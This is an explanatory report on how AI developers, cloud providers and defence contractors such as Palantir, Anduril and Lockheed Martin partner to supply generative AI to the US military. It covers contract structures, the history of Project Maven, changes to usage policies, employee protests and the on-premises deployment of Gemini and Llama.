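# Partnerships between technology firms, weapons manufacturers and defence startups in generative AI

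## Who are the companies, and what does each supply?

Generative AI is software that produces text, computer code, images or plans on request. Military users mostly rely on large language models, which are programs trained on enormous quantities of writing to continue a text one fragment at a time. No company both trains a leading model and builds missiles or warplanes. Since late 2024, AI developers and weapons manufacturers have increasingly worked together, along with the big cloud computing firms and newer defence companies such as Palantir and Anduril. Most of the known alliances are American, and their main customer is the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which since September 2025 also calls itself the Department of War).

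A commander may now use one company's model, on a second company's computers, inside a third company's software, so it is not obvious who controls the result. This became a public dispute in February 2026, when the Trump administration designated the model developer Anthropic a "supply chain risk". The company had refused to loosen its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons (Toh and Mullins, 2026, *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*).

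### Four kinds of company

Model developers train large general-purpose models and sell access to them. The main American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI's was $10 billion, according to a person familiar with the figures cited in *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* (The Information). The Pentagon is a small direct customer by comparison. In July 2025 it gave Google, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI contracts worth up to $200 million each (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). That maximum is just over one per cent of Anthropic's revenue for the quarter, so the contract money alone gives the Pentagon little leverage over the company.

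Cloud providers rent out computing, including on networks that the government has approved for secret work. Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and Google, which also develops models, share a Pentagon contract from 2022 worth up to $9 billion. MeriTalk describes it as the military's streamlined route to commercial cloud services. In September 2026 the Defense Information Systems Agency, the Pentagon's network and computing arm, invited offers for a successor worth up to $21.6 billion over ten years, according to *DISA Seeks Offers for $21.6B JWCC UCM Core Cloud IDIQ* (Edwards, 2026). *Pentagon to solicit entrants for next giant cloud-service contract vehicle* (Wakeman, 2026) reported that the agency wants to add providers to the present four.

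A prime contractor, or prime, holds the main contract with a defence ministry and is responsible for delivery. "The primes" usually means the largest established weapons manufacturers, such as Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman and RTX. Lockheed Martin (2026) reported sales of $20.7 billion for the third quarter of 2026, up from $18.6 billion a year earlier. *Lucro da Lockheed Martin cresce quase 14% no terceiro trimestre* (Cardoso, 2026) puts the company's order backlog at a record $292 billion, about three and a half years of sales at the current rate. Nearly all of that money comes from governments, so a prime has much more to lose than Anthropic does when the Pentagon dislikes its terms.

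Neoprimes are newer companies, usually backed by venture capital, that win main contracts in their own name. Anduril makes drones, missiles and the software that connects them. Palantir, which sells software that brings an organisation's scattered data together, fits the term only loosely because it was founded in 2003 and has traded on the stock market since 2020. *Palantir's US commercial revenue tops government for the first time* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company's revenue nearly doubled to $2.31 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and that its sales to American businesses passed its sales to the US government for the first time. Anduril is smaller, with revenue of $2.2 billion in all of 2025. Investors nevertheless valued it at $61 billion in the spring of 2026, nearly half of Lockheed Martin's $130 billion (Jeans and Wang, 2026, *Anduril in talks to raise funding at about $100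 billion valuation*).

Neoprimes differ from ordinary defence startups in the kind of contract they hold. Startups have typically worked on limited pilot projects. Mathews (2026) describes March 2026 as a possible turning point because the Pentagon had begun to include a few of them in core missions, using the fixed-price deals long standard among established contractors.

### The layers of a military system

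A military system that uses a language model has roughly five layers.

| Layer | What it consists of | Usual supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The numbers that make up a trained model; whoever holds a copy can run it | Model developer |
| Approved computing | Servers and networks with government clearance for data of a given sensitivity | Cloud provider |
| Data platform | Software that gathers records, reports and sensor feeds, and tracks who may see what | Neoprime or information-technology contractor |
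| Application | The screens, standing instructions and tools through which people use the model | Neoprime, prime or model developer |
| Weapon or staff process | Whatever the output finally feeds, from an air-defence battery to a supply order | Prime or neoprime for weapons; the armed forces for staff work |

Suppose a supply officer asks which vehicles in a brigade will run short of parts within a month. The weights contain nothing about that brigade, so the application fetches stock lists and maintenance records from the data platform, limited to what the officer has permission to read. It combines these with the question and standing instructions, and sends the text to the model. The approved servers run the weights and return an answer, which the officer reads and acts on. In an "agentic" system, the model's output can also trigger the next step, such as another search or a draft order,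 and the cycle repeats without further input from the officer. Errors can enter at any layer. The stock list may have an out-of-date number, the standing instructions may be badly worded, or the model may produce a false number.

The table simplifies which companies supply which layers. Anduril's contract with the US Army covers its Lattice software along with what the Pentagon called "integrated hardware, data, computer infrastructure, and technical support services" (quoted in DefenseScoop, 2026), so one company can supply most of the stack. Palantir supplies less of it than its prominence might suggest. It develops no large language models of its own, as The Information notes, and earns its money from software that works on top of other companies' AI. Its best-known military product, the Maven Smart System, is a command and targeting platform that includes models from Anthropic, OpenAI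 and others.

Palantir is not the only company working on the data layer. In July 2026 the federal arm of Accenture, a consultancy, won an order worth up to $821 million over five years to support the Pentagon's War Data Platform (Edwards, 2026, *Accenture Federal Services Wins CDAO Task Order for WDP*). Accenture fits none of the four kinds of company, but its role is to help put data into a standard form that agentic applications can use.

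Some developers release open-weight models, which anyone may download and run, subject to a licence. A prime contractor can use one to run the bottom layer on its own machines, without further involvement from the developer.

### Generative AI and older military AI

Armed forces used AI long before language models. The Pentagon launched Project Maven in 2017 to have technology firms speed up its production of targets and other battlefield intelligence. Much of the early work was image recognition, and Toh and Mullins name Clarifai, a specialist in that field, among the suppliers. An image recogniser labels a picture from a fixed list of terms, such as "truck", and scores how likely each label is to be correct. An autopilot uses readings from motion sensors and satellite navigation to adjust the motors many times a second. Unlike either of these, a language model can summarise a report or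 answer a question that its designers did not foresee, but it is slower, usually needs far more computing power, and can state a falsehood as fluently as a fact.

Most drone autonomy uses older technology than generative AI. Control software and image recognition, running on a small onboard processor, keep the aircraft level, navigate when an enemy jams the satellite signal, and hold the camera on a moving vehicle. A language model may have a role in higher-level tasks, such as turning an operator's typed order into a flight plan for the autopilot.

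Company and government announcements often don't distinguish generative AI from other AI. The Pentagon's notice of the Army contract calls Lattice "AI-enabled", which could describe a product with or without a language model. "Agentic" is more informative because it now nearly always refers to systems built around language models. When an announcement is unclear, the product's inputs and outputs usually show whether it is generative. Software that writes a plan in response to a request in ordinary language is generative, while software that turns camera images into steering commands generally is not.

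Many drone makers develop their own autopilots, but very few companies can train a leading language model. A weapons manufacturer that wants one therefore has to get it from a model developer and accept any conditions the developer sets.

### The vocabulary of the contracts

A prime contractor has a contract directly with the government, while a subcontractor supplies the prime contractor and may have no contract with the government itself. A model developer can be in that position when soldiers use its model inside another company's software. It then depends on the prime contractor to pass its conditions on to the military.

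Money moves along the same chain, and a prime contractor often adds a charge for handling a subcontractor's product. The Pentagon has tried to buy more directly. Bloomberg Government's *New Pentagon Cloud Program Will Eat Into Vendors’ Revenue* explains that the 2022 cloud contract shifted spending from integrators, firms that assemble and resell other companies' technology, to the four cloud providers. The Navy, for example, has placed orders with all four, according to a notice on the military's news service DVIDS. Bloomberg Government expected the four to compete for each order, but OrangeSlices AI's *AWS awarded $398M Missile Defense Agency (MDA) Cloud Environment Off-Premise Segment 2* (2026) lists only one bidder for a $398 million order that Amazon won from the Missile Defense Agency.

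Large neoprimes now hold enterprise contracts, which set prices in advance and let the customer order as needed. Nextgov's *Army, Anduril enter into new $20B enterprise agreement* (2026) describes this arrangement for both Palantir and Anduril. Palantir's 2025 agreement merged 75 Army contracts under a ceiling of $10 billion, according to GovCon Wire. Anduril's, from March 2026, merged more than 120 separate purchases under a ceiling of $20 billion over ten years. The U.S. Army (2026) called the $20 billion a maximum potential value, "not an obligated amount", though headlines tend to report such ceilings as sales. If the Army spent all of it evenly, Anduril would receive $2 billion a year, close to its entire revenue for 2025.

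An other transaction agreement, often used for prototypes, is exempt from many ordinary procurement rules. The parties can negotiate terms that a standard contract would fix, such as rights in the resulting software. If the Pentagon chose the company by competition and the prototype succeeds, it can usually award that company a production deal, which may be much larger, without holding a new competition.

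Security levels determine where a model may run. The Pentagon grades cloud services by the sensitivity of the data they may hold. Impact Level 2 is for public and other low-risk information, Level 4 for controlled but unclassified information, Level 5 for more sensitive unclassified data, and Level 6 for material classified up to Secret. Top Secret work uses separate networks outside this scale. The successor cloud contract is to cover the whole range. An officer planning with Secret data cannot use a publicly available model until somebody has installed it on a Secret network and an official has approved it there. Some of these networks are air-gapped, meaning they have no connection to outside networks, so a model developer cannot monitor from its own offices what users type on them.

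A usage policy is the model developer's contractual list of forbidden uses. By contrast, an "any lawful use" clause lets the military use a model for anything the law permits, whatever the supplier's own policy. Both differ from a refusal, in which a model declines a user's request. The two parties can change a usage policy by signing a new agreement, but changing what a model refuses takes further training or new standing instructions, and the result is less predictable.

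### Forms of alliance

Companies use the word "partnership" for several different arrangements. The most common is a licence, in which the owner of a product lets someone else use it on stated terms but keeps ownership. Most deals over models are licences, and the military also uses the Maven Smart System under licence. Toh and Mullins point out that taxpayers paid to develop that platform, yet Palantir owns it and licenses it to the US military and its allies. They say the armed forces are mostly "renting" their AI, and argue that this limits the military's ability to oversee it.

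In a joint product, two companies both contribute components and engineers, as Anduril and Meta have done with a headset for soldiers. Each then needs the other's cooperation to change the product. A joint bid is narrower and more temporary. Companies that might otherwise compete make one offer for a government contract, and if they win, one typically signs as prime contractor and the others become its subcontractors.

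The last form is investment or merger. The venture capital firms Thrive Capital and Andreessen Horowitz led a $5 billion funding round for Anduril in 2026, as Jeans and Wang reported. Such investors gain a stake in the company and perhaps a seat on its board, but no direct say over how a soldier uses a given drone. A merger goes much further because it puts both companies under one management, so a supplier can no longer turn down its partner's terms.

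### What "control" means

Control of a military AI system consists of four powers, which different companies and the military can hold separately. No single party holds all four in any of these alliances, so understanding each alliance requires identifying who holds which power.

The first is the power to set the permitted uses. A model developer claims this power through a usage policy, and the military takes it back through an "any lawful use" clause. Such terms are hard to enforce without the second power, which is to see how the model is actually used. Whoever keeps the logs has that power, and on a classified network that is unlikely to be the model developer. The successor cloud contract requires providers to audit, log and monitor, according to Edwards. But a record of when a server was busy doesn't show what an officer asked or what the answer was for.

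The third is the power to change or stop the system. A developer that runs its model on its own computers can quickly change it or cut off a customer. Once a copy of the model's weights is on a government network, the developer may need the customer's cooperation even to install an update.

The fourth is the power to replace a supplier, which the customer has only if a substitute exists and switching is manageable. The new cloud contract makes switching partly easier by requiring providers to let data and applications be moved out in standard formats. Replacing a model is harder than moving data, because the standing instructions, tests and users' habits have all developed around one model's behaviour, and a different model will give different answers to the same questions.

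## Why did technology firms return to military work?

### Project Maven and Google's exit

The present alliances grew out of a dispute over one small contract. On 26 April 2017 Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defence, founded Project Maven with a memorandum, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team* (2017). He told the new team to automate part of the work of analysts who watched drone video for the campaign against Islamic State. Staff would label footage, buy or write image-recognition software, and fit it into existing military systems in 90-day sprints. Later that year the department said the team would begin with 38 classes of objects.

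The early software worked badly. Special operations troops in Somalia found it useless and disconnected it, according to Katrina Manson's history of the project, which Kraus (2026) reviews in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*. The software later improved enough to detect a person hiding in bushes during a live raid, whom all the human screeners had missed, but more than half of its detections were still wrong.

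Google joined Project Maven in late 2017, and its staff learned of the work from press reports in March 2018. Managers told them it was "only" a $9 million project, but leaks showed that senior executives thought it could bring in $250 million a year, according to The Intercept (2019). More than 3,100 employees signed a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, which The New York Times quoted as opening with "We believe that Google should not be in the business of war". Several people resigned. On 1 June 2018 Google said it would let the contract expire the following March.

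Google then published a set of AI principles, promising not to design or deploy AI for weapons, or for anything else meant mainly to injure people or to help others do so directly. It also ruled out surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". But in the same post, it said it would keep working with armed forces on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, and search and rescue.

Google's exit from Maven was only partial. The protest ended its own work on the project, but Google could no longer stop the use of what it had already delivered. Kraus writes that Google's algorithms supported operations in Afghanistan until the contract ended in 2019, and that the Maven team kept using them afterwards with a different company maintaining them. That use stopped only in early 2020, when Apple bought the maintenance company and ended its military work. Kent Walker, a Google senior vice president,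 had told staff that the new contractor would run some of the workload on Google's ordinary cloud service.

Palantir gained the most. Toh and Mullins write that it quickly took over Google's contract, and The Next Web (2019) relayed a report that Palantir's engineers were building software to analyse drone video under the internal name "Tron". Kraus describes Palantir starting earlier and in a different role. In 2018 Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran Maven, began working with Palantir and others on a platform to display data, video and detections together. Palantir's prototype became the Maven Smart System, which remained in place as the suppliers of algorithms changed. *Pentagon certified Palantir as only supplier for artificial intelligence targeting tool* (Poulson, 2023) reported that by May 2023 the Pentagon was publishing a justification for buying the system without competition.

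### How the companies rewrote their rules

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy banned both "weapons development" and "military and warfare". The new version still banned using the service to "develop or use weapons" but dropped "military and warfare". OpenAI did not announce the change, which became widely known through The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024). The company said it wanted a clearer, more readable document. A spokesperson later said it also hoped to pursue some national security work, such as cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who studies military technology, told The Intercept that the narrower wording could let OpenAI support military operations as long as it stayed out of weapons development, narrowly defined.

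The policy has since grown longer and appears stricter. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November 2026, forbid developing, procuring or using weapons, and any national security use that OpenAI has not reviewed and approved. But the company may exempt particular partners from some of these rules case by case. It says that all customers must still preserve human judgment over the use of force and respect its ban on mass domestic surveillance. Beyond that, outsiders can no longer tell from the public policy what the Pentagon may do with the models, because a separate agreement sets those terms.

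Anthropic had done the same in June 2024, leaving its general policy unchanged and writing exceptions into government contracts. Anthropic said these would let selected agencies use Claude for lawful foreign intelligence analysis, including advance warning of possible military activity. The bans on designing or using weapons, on disinformation campaigns and on malicious cyber operations remained. Anthropic's *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* lists what the company considers before granting an exception, including the agency's legal authorities, the independent oversight of the agency, and its willingness to keep talking to Anthropic. The company thus kept the power to set permitted uses, a power the Pentagon contested in 2026.

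Meta announced in early November 2024 that partners could use Llama, its family of open-weight models, for military work. Llama's licence had barred military uses, and Gizmodo described the announcement as a shift away from that policy. *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (Clegg, 2024) named fourteen partners, including Lockheed Martin, Palantir and Anduril. Oracle was building a tool to help technicians search aircraft maintenance documents. Scale AI, a data-labelling company, was adapting Llama for work much closer to combat, including "planning operations and identifying adversaries' vulnerabilities". Anyone could already download the weights, so Meta was mainly giving legal permission rather than technical access.

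On 4 February 2025, Google dropped its pledge not to develop AI for weapons. In *Responsible AI*, it replaced the 2018 list of applications it would not pursue with three general aims: "bold innovation", "responsible development and deployment", and "collaborative progress". Google promised that its work would be "consistent with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights", a phrase carried over from the old list, and that it would judge each time whether benefits substantially outweigh risks. Employees would find it much harder to show that the company had weighed benefits and risks wrongly than that it had broken a flat ban. Human Rights Watch's *Google Announces Willingness to Develop AI for Weapons* (2025) treated the change as a retreat from the company's own principles. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has insisted that the principles "haven't changed",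 according to Turner in *Why I Left Google DeepMind*.

### What moved them

Money is the obvious explanation, though the first contracts were small compared with the developers' other sales. The prospect of later contracts was more attractive. Within days of OpenAI's change, Palazzolo suggested in *ChatGPT Coming To an Army Near You* that it could open a lucrative defence market. Kraus reports that the Pentagon's latest budget request includes $58.5 billion for AI-enabled command and control and another $54 billion for autonomous and remotely operated systems. Model developers would receive only a fraction of that. Google's executives had reasoned similarly in 2018, when they saw a $9 million contract as a way to win bigger ones.

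In public the companies talked more about China and democracy. OpenAI (2024) wrote in October that "democracies should continue to take the lead in AI development". Google's post four months later used nearly the same words, and both posts went on to cite freedom and respect for human rights. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had presented AI as a contest between democratic and authoritarian states in a July 2024 newspaper article, which GZERO Media (2024) summarised. But OpenAI had dropped its military ban six months before that article, in January 2024, citing clarity and cyber defence. Executives may have had China in mind at the time, but they did not give it as a reason.

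Meta had a more specific reason to bring up China, because reports had just appeared that Chinese military researchers were using Llama. Clegg argued that a global standard for open models would emerge whether or not the United States took part, and that it should be American. Fortune (2024) interpreted his post as mainly an attempt to present Meta's version of open-source AI as the right one. Both readings can be true, because Washington would be less likely to restrict open-weight models if it saw them as a national asset, and Meta would benefit.

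Political pressure better explains why companies accepted "any lawful use" clauses than why they returned to military work at all. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all changed their rules before Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. The Biden White House encouraged them, and OpenAI published its October 2024 statement on the day of a presidential memorandum about AI and national security. Google changed its rules two weeks after the inauguration, but the timing is only suggestive. The evidence of pressure is much stronger for 2026. Nolan (2026) observed in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* that, once the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, Google could argue that refusing the same terms carried serious legal and business risks.

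Conviction is harder to test, because executives would give the same public reasons whether or not they were sincere. Some people involved clearly believed that the work would save lives. Cukor gave some of his early suppliers a book about the rescue of Yazidi women whom Islamic State had abducted. A member of the Maven team later blamed Google's resistance for a US drone strike in Kabul that killed ten civilians, arguing that better software would have prevented it. Nobody can check that claim, and the project's error rates in its first years are a reason to doubt it. Anthropic's conduct is better evidence of conviction. It sought out intelligence agencies as customers, but later gave up its Pentagon contracts rather than drop two restrictions, which a company that cared only about government revenue would not have done. Taking a principled position also had some commercial value, however,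 since customers boycotted ChatGPT after OpenAI accepted a deal.

The technology had also changed. Google's engineers had worked on Maven under a contract written for that project. By 2024, a model sold to accountants and programmers could also summarise an intelligence report, so a developer could serve the military without building a product specifically for it. Google said in 2025 that AI had become "a general-purpose technology". OpenAI has attributed the "evolution" of its position to changes in AI capabilities, safeguards and the global threat environment.

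Partnerships with cloud providers made it easier for technology firms to return to military work. Anthropic first offered Claude to spy agencies through Amazon's marketplace for the US intelligence community, and Meta relied on Amazon and Microsoft to host Llama on secure clouds. A model developer that worked with these providers did not have to build a classified data centre or wait years for its own approvals. This explains why companies could get military customers so quickly and why so many of the arrangements involve three or more firms, but not why companies wanted those customers.

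### Why weapons manufacturers license models

Training their own language models would make little economic sense for primes and neoprimes, though they could in principle do it. A leading model requires enormous computing clusters and researchers whom the big laboratories pay extremely well, and it may be out of date within a year. OpenAI can spread the cost over hundreds of millions of users, while a weapons manufacturer would have to recover it from a handful of defence ministries.

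A weapons manufacturer would gain little by training its own model from scratch. Manufacturers and armies mostly need a model for the same tasks as a bank does, such as reading, summarising and writing code. Their data is specialised, but a company can add it to an existing model later. It can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, or have its software fetch the relevant records with each question. Scale AI fine-tuned Llama. Lockheed Martin put Llama into its internal AI Factory and got a usable model without paying for the original training.

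Licensing also reduces Palantir's risk of backing the wrong model, because the company can add better ones as they appear. But a supplier may withdraw its model or attach conditions to its use. Open-weight models reduce that risk, which helps explain why so many defence companies were on Meta's list.

Toh and Mullins trace the Pentagon's reliance on commercial technology to a policy that took hold by the end of the 1970s. The shift sped up over the next two decades, when the Pentagon shed much of its own capacity to develop weapons and maintain systems. By the time language models arrived, it was already in the habit of buying commercial technology.

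### Executives in the Army Reserve

In June 2025 the US Army commissioned four technology executives as lieutenant colonels in its Reserve. They were Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer; Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer; Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer; and Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's head of research. They joined a new part-time unit, Detachment 201, to advise the Army on adopting technology.

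Critics saw a conflict of interest, because the officers' companies sold to the military or hoped to. An executive might steer the Army towards an employer's product, or learn of the Army's plans before competitors did. The Army replied that the four were advisers with no say over contracts, and that they would stay out of matters involving their employers. That reply is reasonable for particular purchases, but weaker for the earlier and vaguer decisions about what kinds of software the Army needs. Advice at that stage can favour a whole industry without breaking a rule about any one company.

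### What employees have achieved since

Staff opposition revived in 2026, when the Pentagon pressed developers to accept "any lawful use" clauses. On 13 March a group of OpenAI and Google employees filed a brief supporting Anthropic's challenge to the supply-chain-risk designation. They signed "in their personal capacities", according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, signed a brief on Anthropic's side, Turner recounts. It was unusual for employees to defend a competitor in court. The appeals court ruled against Anthropic in September.

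Protest came closest to changing a contract at OpenAI. The company signed with the Pentagon soon after Anthropic's refusal, and at least one senior employee resigned. Nolan reported that Altman apologised for a deal that had looked "sloppy and opportunistic" and said the company would renegotiate parts of it. In July, OpenAI published national security principles after what *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) called listening sessions across the company. The same post said that OpenAI's Pentagon agreement ruled out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. It is unclear how much of this the staff achieved, because customers were also protesting.

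Google's employees failed to stop a deal for classified work. Close to 600 signed an open letter in April 2026, when news leaked that an agreement was likely, and the total later reached about a thousand. Turner, then a research scientist at Google DeepMind, spent two months trying to stop the deal, while senior managers insisted that the company would not give in. Google signed it and told staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the US military. A Google director left in June, saying that management had "lost its moral compass" (Collins, 2026, *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*).

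More researchers left in October. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) notes that Sofia Liguori, an engineer at Google DeepMind, resigned over the company's existing military contracts rather than speculative fears of an AI apocalypse. Andreas Kirsch, another researcher, told the BBC that Google seemed to have no right to veto the Pentagon's uses of its AI and to know little about them. *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* (王, 2026) relays both interviews and Google's reply. The company said that it reviews public-sector contracts through a consistent process, follows its AI principles, and gives staff safe channels for raising concerns, but it did not offer to change the agreement.

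Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Maven, told Fortune that layoffs had weakened employees' position across the industry. She also said that Google had closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network after 2018, which made organising harder. A current researcher said that many colleagues did not know about the deal. Google's alternatives had also changed. In 2018 it could let a $9 million contract run out and risk little more than future sales. In 2026 seven other companies had signed similar agreements, as EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026) noted, and the one developer that refused had lost its Pentagon contracts and its place as a subcontractor to others.

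## What do traditional weapons manufacturers use the models for?

Lockheed Martin, the world's largest contractor by defence revenue, is the best-documented case among the established weapons manufacturers, although most of the evidence comes from its own press releases, its executives or its suppliers. Google agreed to supply Lockheed with its Gemini language models before Google employees protested in 2026 about what the Pentagon might do with them.

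### Lockheed Martin's AI Factory

AI Factory is Lockheed's internal service for building and running AI. It combines shared computers, a collection of models, and software for training, testing and installing them. Hartford Business Journal's *Shelton hub helps defense giant Lockheed Martin deploy AI* traces it to older AI work at Sikorsky, a helicopter maker that Lockheed bought in 2015, where engineers used data to predict when parts would fail. That team proposed a company-wide AI centre, which opened in 2021 and now has about 350 engineers. They supply tools to the rest of the company so that each weapons programme does not have to build its own.

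The main hardware is a cluster of processors from the chip designer NVIDIA, on Lockheed's own premises. In NVIDIA's undated case study, *Boosting Innovation and Cutting Costs Through Lockheed Martin’s AI Factory*, Greg Forrest, who runs the AI Factory, says Lockheed chose this arrangement partly because its rules require its data to stay on site or inside classified environments, and partly because of cost. Cloud services charge by the token, a fragment of text that a model reads or writes, while a company with its own machines pays for the machines and the electricity. Lockheed's cluster was processing more than a billion tokens a week at the time of the case study, and more than six billion by June 2025, according to *Beyond Pilots*, a set of company slides (Droskoski, 2025). Lockheed still rents cloud computing for unclassified work and for temporary peaks when demand exceeds the cluster's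 capacity.

Forrest told the Hartford Business Journal that Lockheed must also show military customers "the lineage of how we built these models from start to finish". Lockheed can do that for a model it trains itself, such as a radar classifier. For a licensed language model, it can document its own fine-tuning and tests but usually has to rely on the developer's account of the original training.

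Most employees know the AI Factory through LMText Navigator, a chatbot that Lockheed Martin (2024) introduced to its American staff on 8 October 2024. The company listed three early uses: analysing data after missions, writing and testing code, and finding answers in production-line documents. Navigator runs inside Lockheed's network, so staff can ask it about internal documents without sending those documents to an outside company.

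### Four agreements in a year

The first partnership was with Meta, which makes Llama. On 4 November 2024, Lockheed Martin (2024) announced that its engineers had built Llama into its Navigator tool to generate code, analyse data and improve business processes. More than 40,000 employees were already using Navigator, which was less than a month old, but the company did not say how much of their work involved Llama.

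In December Lockheed Martin (2024) said it would add Granite, IBM's family of language models, to the AI Factory's tools so that engineers could build their own assistants and agents. It said more than 10,000 developers and engineers had access to the tools, but this figure doesn't show how many chose Granite.

The first Google agreement followed on 27 March 2025, seven weeks after Google dropped its pledge not to develop AI for weapons. Lockheed Martin (2025) described only an "intent to integrate" Google's generative AI and set no date. It named eight areas of use, from intelligence analysis and "real-time decision-making" to staff training.

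The second agreement, in October 2025, was more specific. Lockheed Martin (2025) said it would bring Gemini into the AI Factory on Google Distributed Cloud, a version of Google's cloud that runs in a customer's own building. The plan included air-gapped systems, but the first phase covered only Lockheed's unclassified environment. TechTarget's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro extends on-prem GenAI support* described Gemini as the first leading proprietary model that customers could run on their own premises, and noted that OpenAI and Anthropic did not offer this for their latest models. Companies that wanted a leading proprietary model and needed to keep their data on site therefore had few suppliers to choose from.

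| Lockheed's partner | Date | Stated purpose | Public evidence of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta (Llama) | November 2024 | Code, data analysis and business processes, through Navigator | In use; Llama's share of the work is unknown |
| IBM (Granite) | December 2024 | Coding, assistants and agents in AI Factory tools | Announced; no user figures for Granite itself |
| Google Cloud | March 2025 | Eight areas, including intelligence analysis | Statement of intent |
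| Google (Gemini) | October 2025 | Data analysis, research and logistics on Lockheed's premises | First phase announced; no public confirmation that it is running |
| Oracle, NVIDIA and Meta | December 2025 | A version of the AI Factory for government agencies | On sale |

By the spring of 2026, more than 80,000 Lockheed Martin employees, about two-thirds of the workforce, used Navigator, and the system included about 20,000 AI agents, according to the Hartford Business Journal. A companion tool called Genesis lets teams adapt agents to particular tasks, using language models on the central cluster. These figures do not show which developer's model employees are using. Lockheed Martin's *Astris AI* says that the versions of Navigator and Genesis the company sells to others run on open-weight models. There is therefore better evidence that Lockheed depends on models like Llama than that it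 depends on Gemini.

Lockheed sells these tools through a subsidiary, Astris AI. Lockheed Martin's *Astris AI for Government™ Solutions to Accelerate Secure AI Adoption* (2025) announced a package for federal agencies that combines the company's own software with Oracle's cloud, NVIDIA's software and Meta's open models. Lockheed has thus become a distributor of Meta's models. It promised that customers would avoid "vendor lock-in", but the announcement's small print said that the product descriptions were "not a commitment to deliver any material, code, or functionality". Private companies have also signed up. X-Bow was the first to use the system for rocket production, according to Aerospace America's *Lockheed’s AI Factory* (2026), and Albany Engineered Composites, an aerospace parts manufacturer, agreed a deal in January 2026.

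### Running a closed model on the manufacturer's own machines

Lockheed's engineers copy an open-weight model such as Llama to the cluster and run it there. Meta does not see the questions they ask and cannot switch off the copy, so it can control their use only through the licence.

Google keeps Gemini's weights secret, so it needs a way to install them in a customer's building without letting the customer copy them. Lockheed and Google have not published the details of their installation, but Google's manuals describe how the product generally works. The product comes in two versions, one connected to Google and one air-gapped.

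Google Cloud's *How it works* sets out the procedure for the connected version:

1. The customer buys a server that Google has certified, a Dell machine with eight NVIDIA processors, and gives Google its identification numbers.
2. A Google technician visits the site to install and configure the software.
3. Gemini runs inside "confidential virtual machines". These are sealed compartments that keep their contents encrypted while in use, so that even the people who administer the server cannot read them.
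4. Employees' questions travel to the server over the local network, and the answers return the same way.
5. The server keeps sending Google cryptographic proof that nobody has altered the sealed software. If contact fails for more than 30 minutes in a row, the compartments shut down until it resumes.

The customer therefore has the weights on its premises but cannot inspect them or move them to another machine. Hecht, in *NVIDIA Brings Agentic AI Reasoning to Enterprises With Google Cloud*, calls this "dual-layer protection", because the same encryption hides the customer's questions from outsiders and the model from the customer. According to Google Cloud's *Overview of Gemini on GDC connected API*, Google manages the software, while the customer looks after the hardware and keeps its data on site. Google can tell whether the server is running approved software, but the system is not designed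 to send it the employees' questions. Since the model stops without regular contact, Google could presumably also stop it deliberately.

The air-gapped version never connects to Google, so Google cannot send an update or shut the model down remotely. Google Cloud's *About Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped* explains that somebody downloads the software on a computer with internet access, then carries it across on a portable drive. A checksum, a short code calculated from the file, shows whether the copy is intact. The customer or a partner company then manages the system locally, according to Google Cloud's *Documentación de Google Distributed Cloud con air gap*.

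*New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud* (Sambi, 2026) describes a component that logs every request to a model, but on a disconnected network those logs stay with the customer. Google employees objected to this lack of oversight in their April 2026 letter about classified Pentagon work, arguing that "trust us" would be the only safeguard against autonomous weapons and mass surveillance (The Next Web, *Google's AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*). The same reasoning applies to a weapons manufacturer's classified network.

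A developer can still protect its weights without a connection. Cirrascale, a cloud company that resells Gemini on disconnected servers, described its method in VentureBeat's *Google’s Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server* (2026). The model is held only in the server's working memory and is erased when the power goes off. If someone tampers with the server, it shuts down and has to go back to Cirrascale, Dell or Google. To get a new version of Gemini, the customer either connects the server briefly over a private line or replaces it. Cirrascale is describing a product it sells, and Lockheed's arrangement may differ.

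An unclassified system can also be air-gapped, so Lockheed's first phase could use either version. Two months before the agreement, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the air-gapped version was generally available while the connected one was still in preview. Technicians working on classified systems would also need security clearances.

Customers who run Gemini on their own premises may also get an older or smaller model than the public can use. Google's manual for the connected version lists only Gemini 2.5 Flash, a fast, lightweight model from 2025. In April 2026 Sambi announced a preview of newer Flash models. Cirrascale's chief executive, however, said his customers would get "full blown Gemini".

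### Office work, engineering and intelligence

The best evidence is for office work. Lockheed writes many bids for government contracts, and Forrest says in the NVIDIA case study that its engineers connected an open model to the company's large archive of old ones. The software finds relevant passages in past bids, and the model summarises them and drafts new text. Forrest says this has made writing bids more efficient, but gives no figures for the time saved or the errors introduced. Employees also use Navigator to summarise long documents and research papers.

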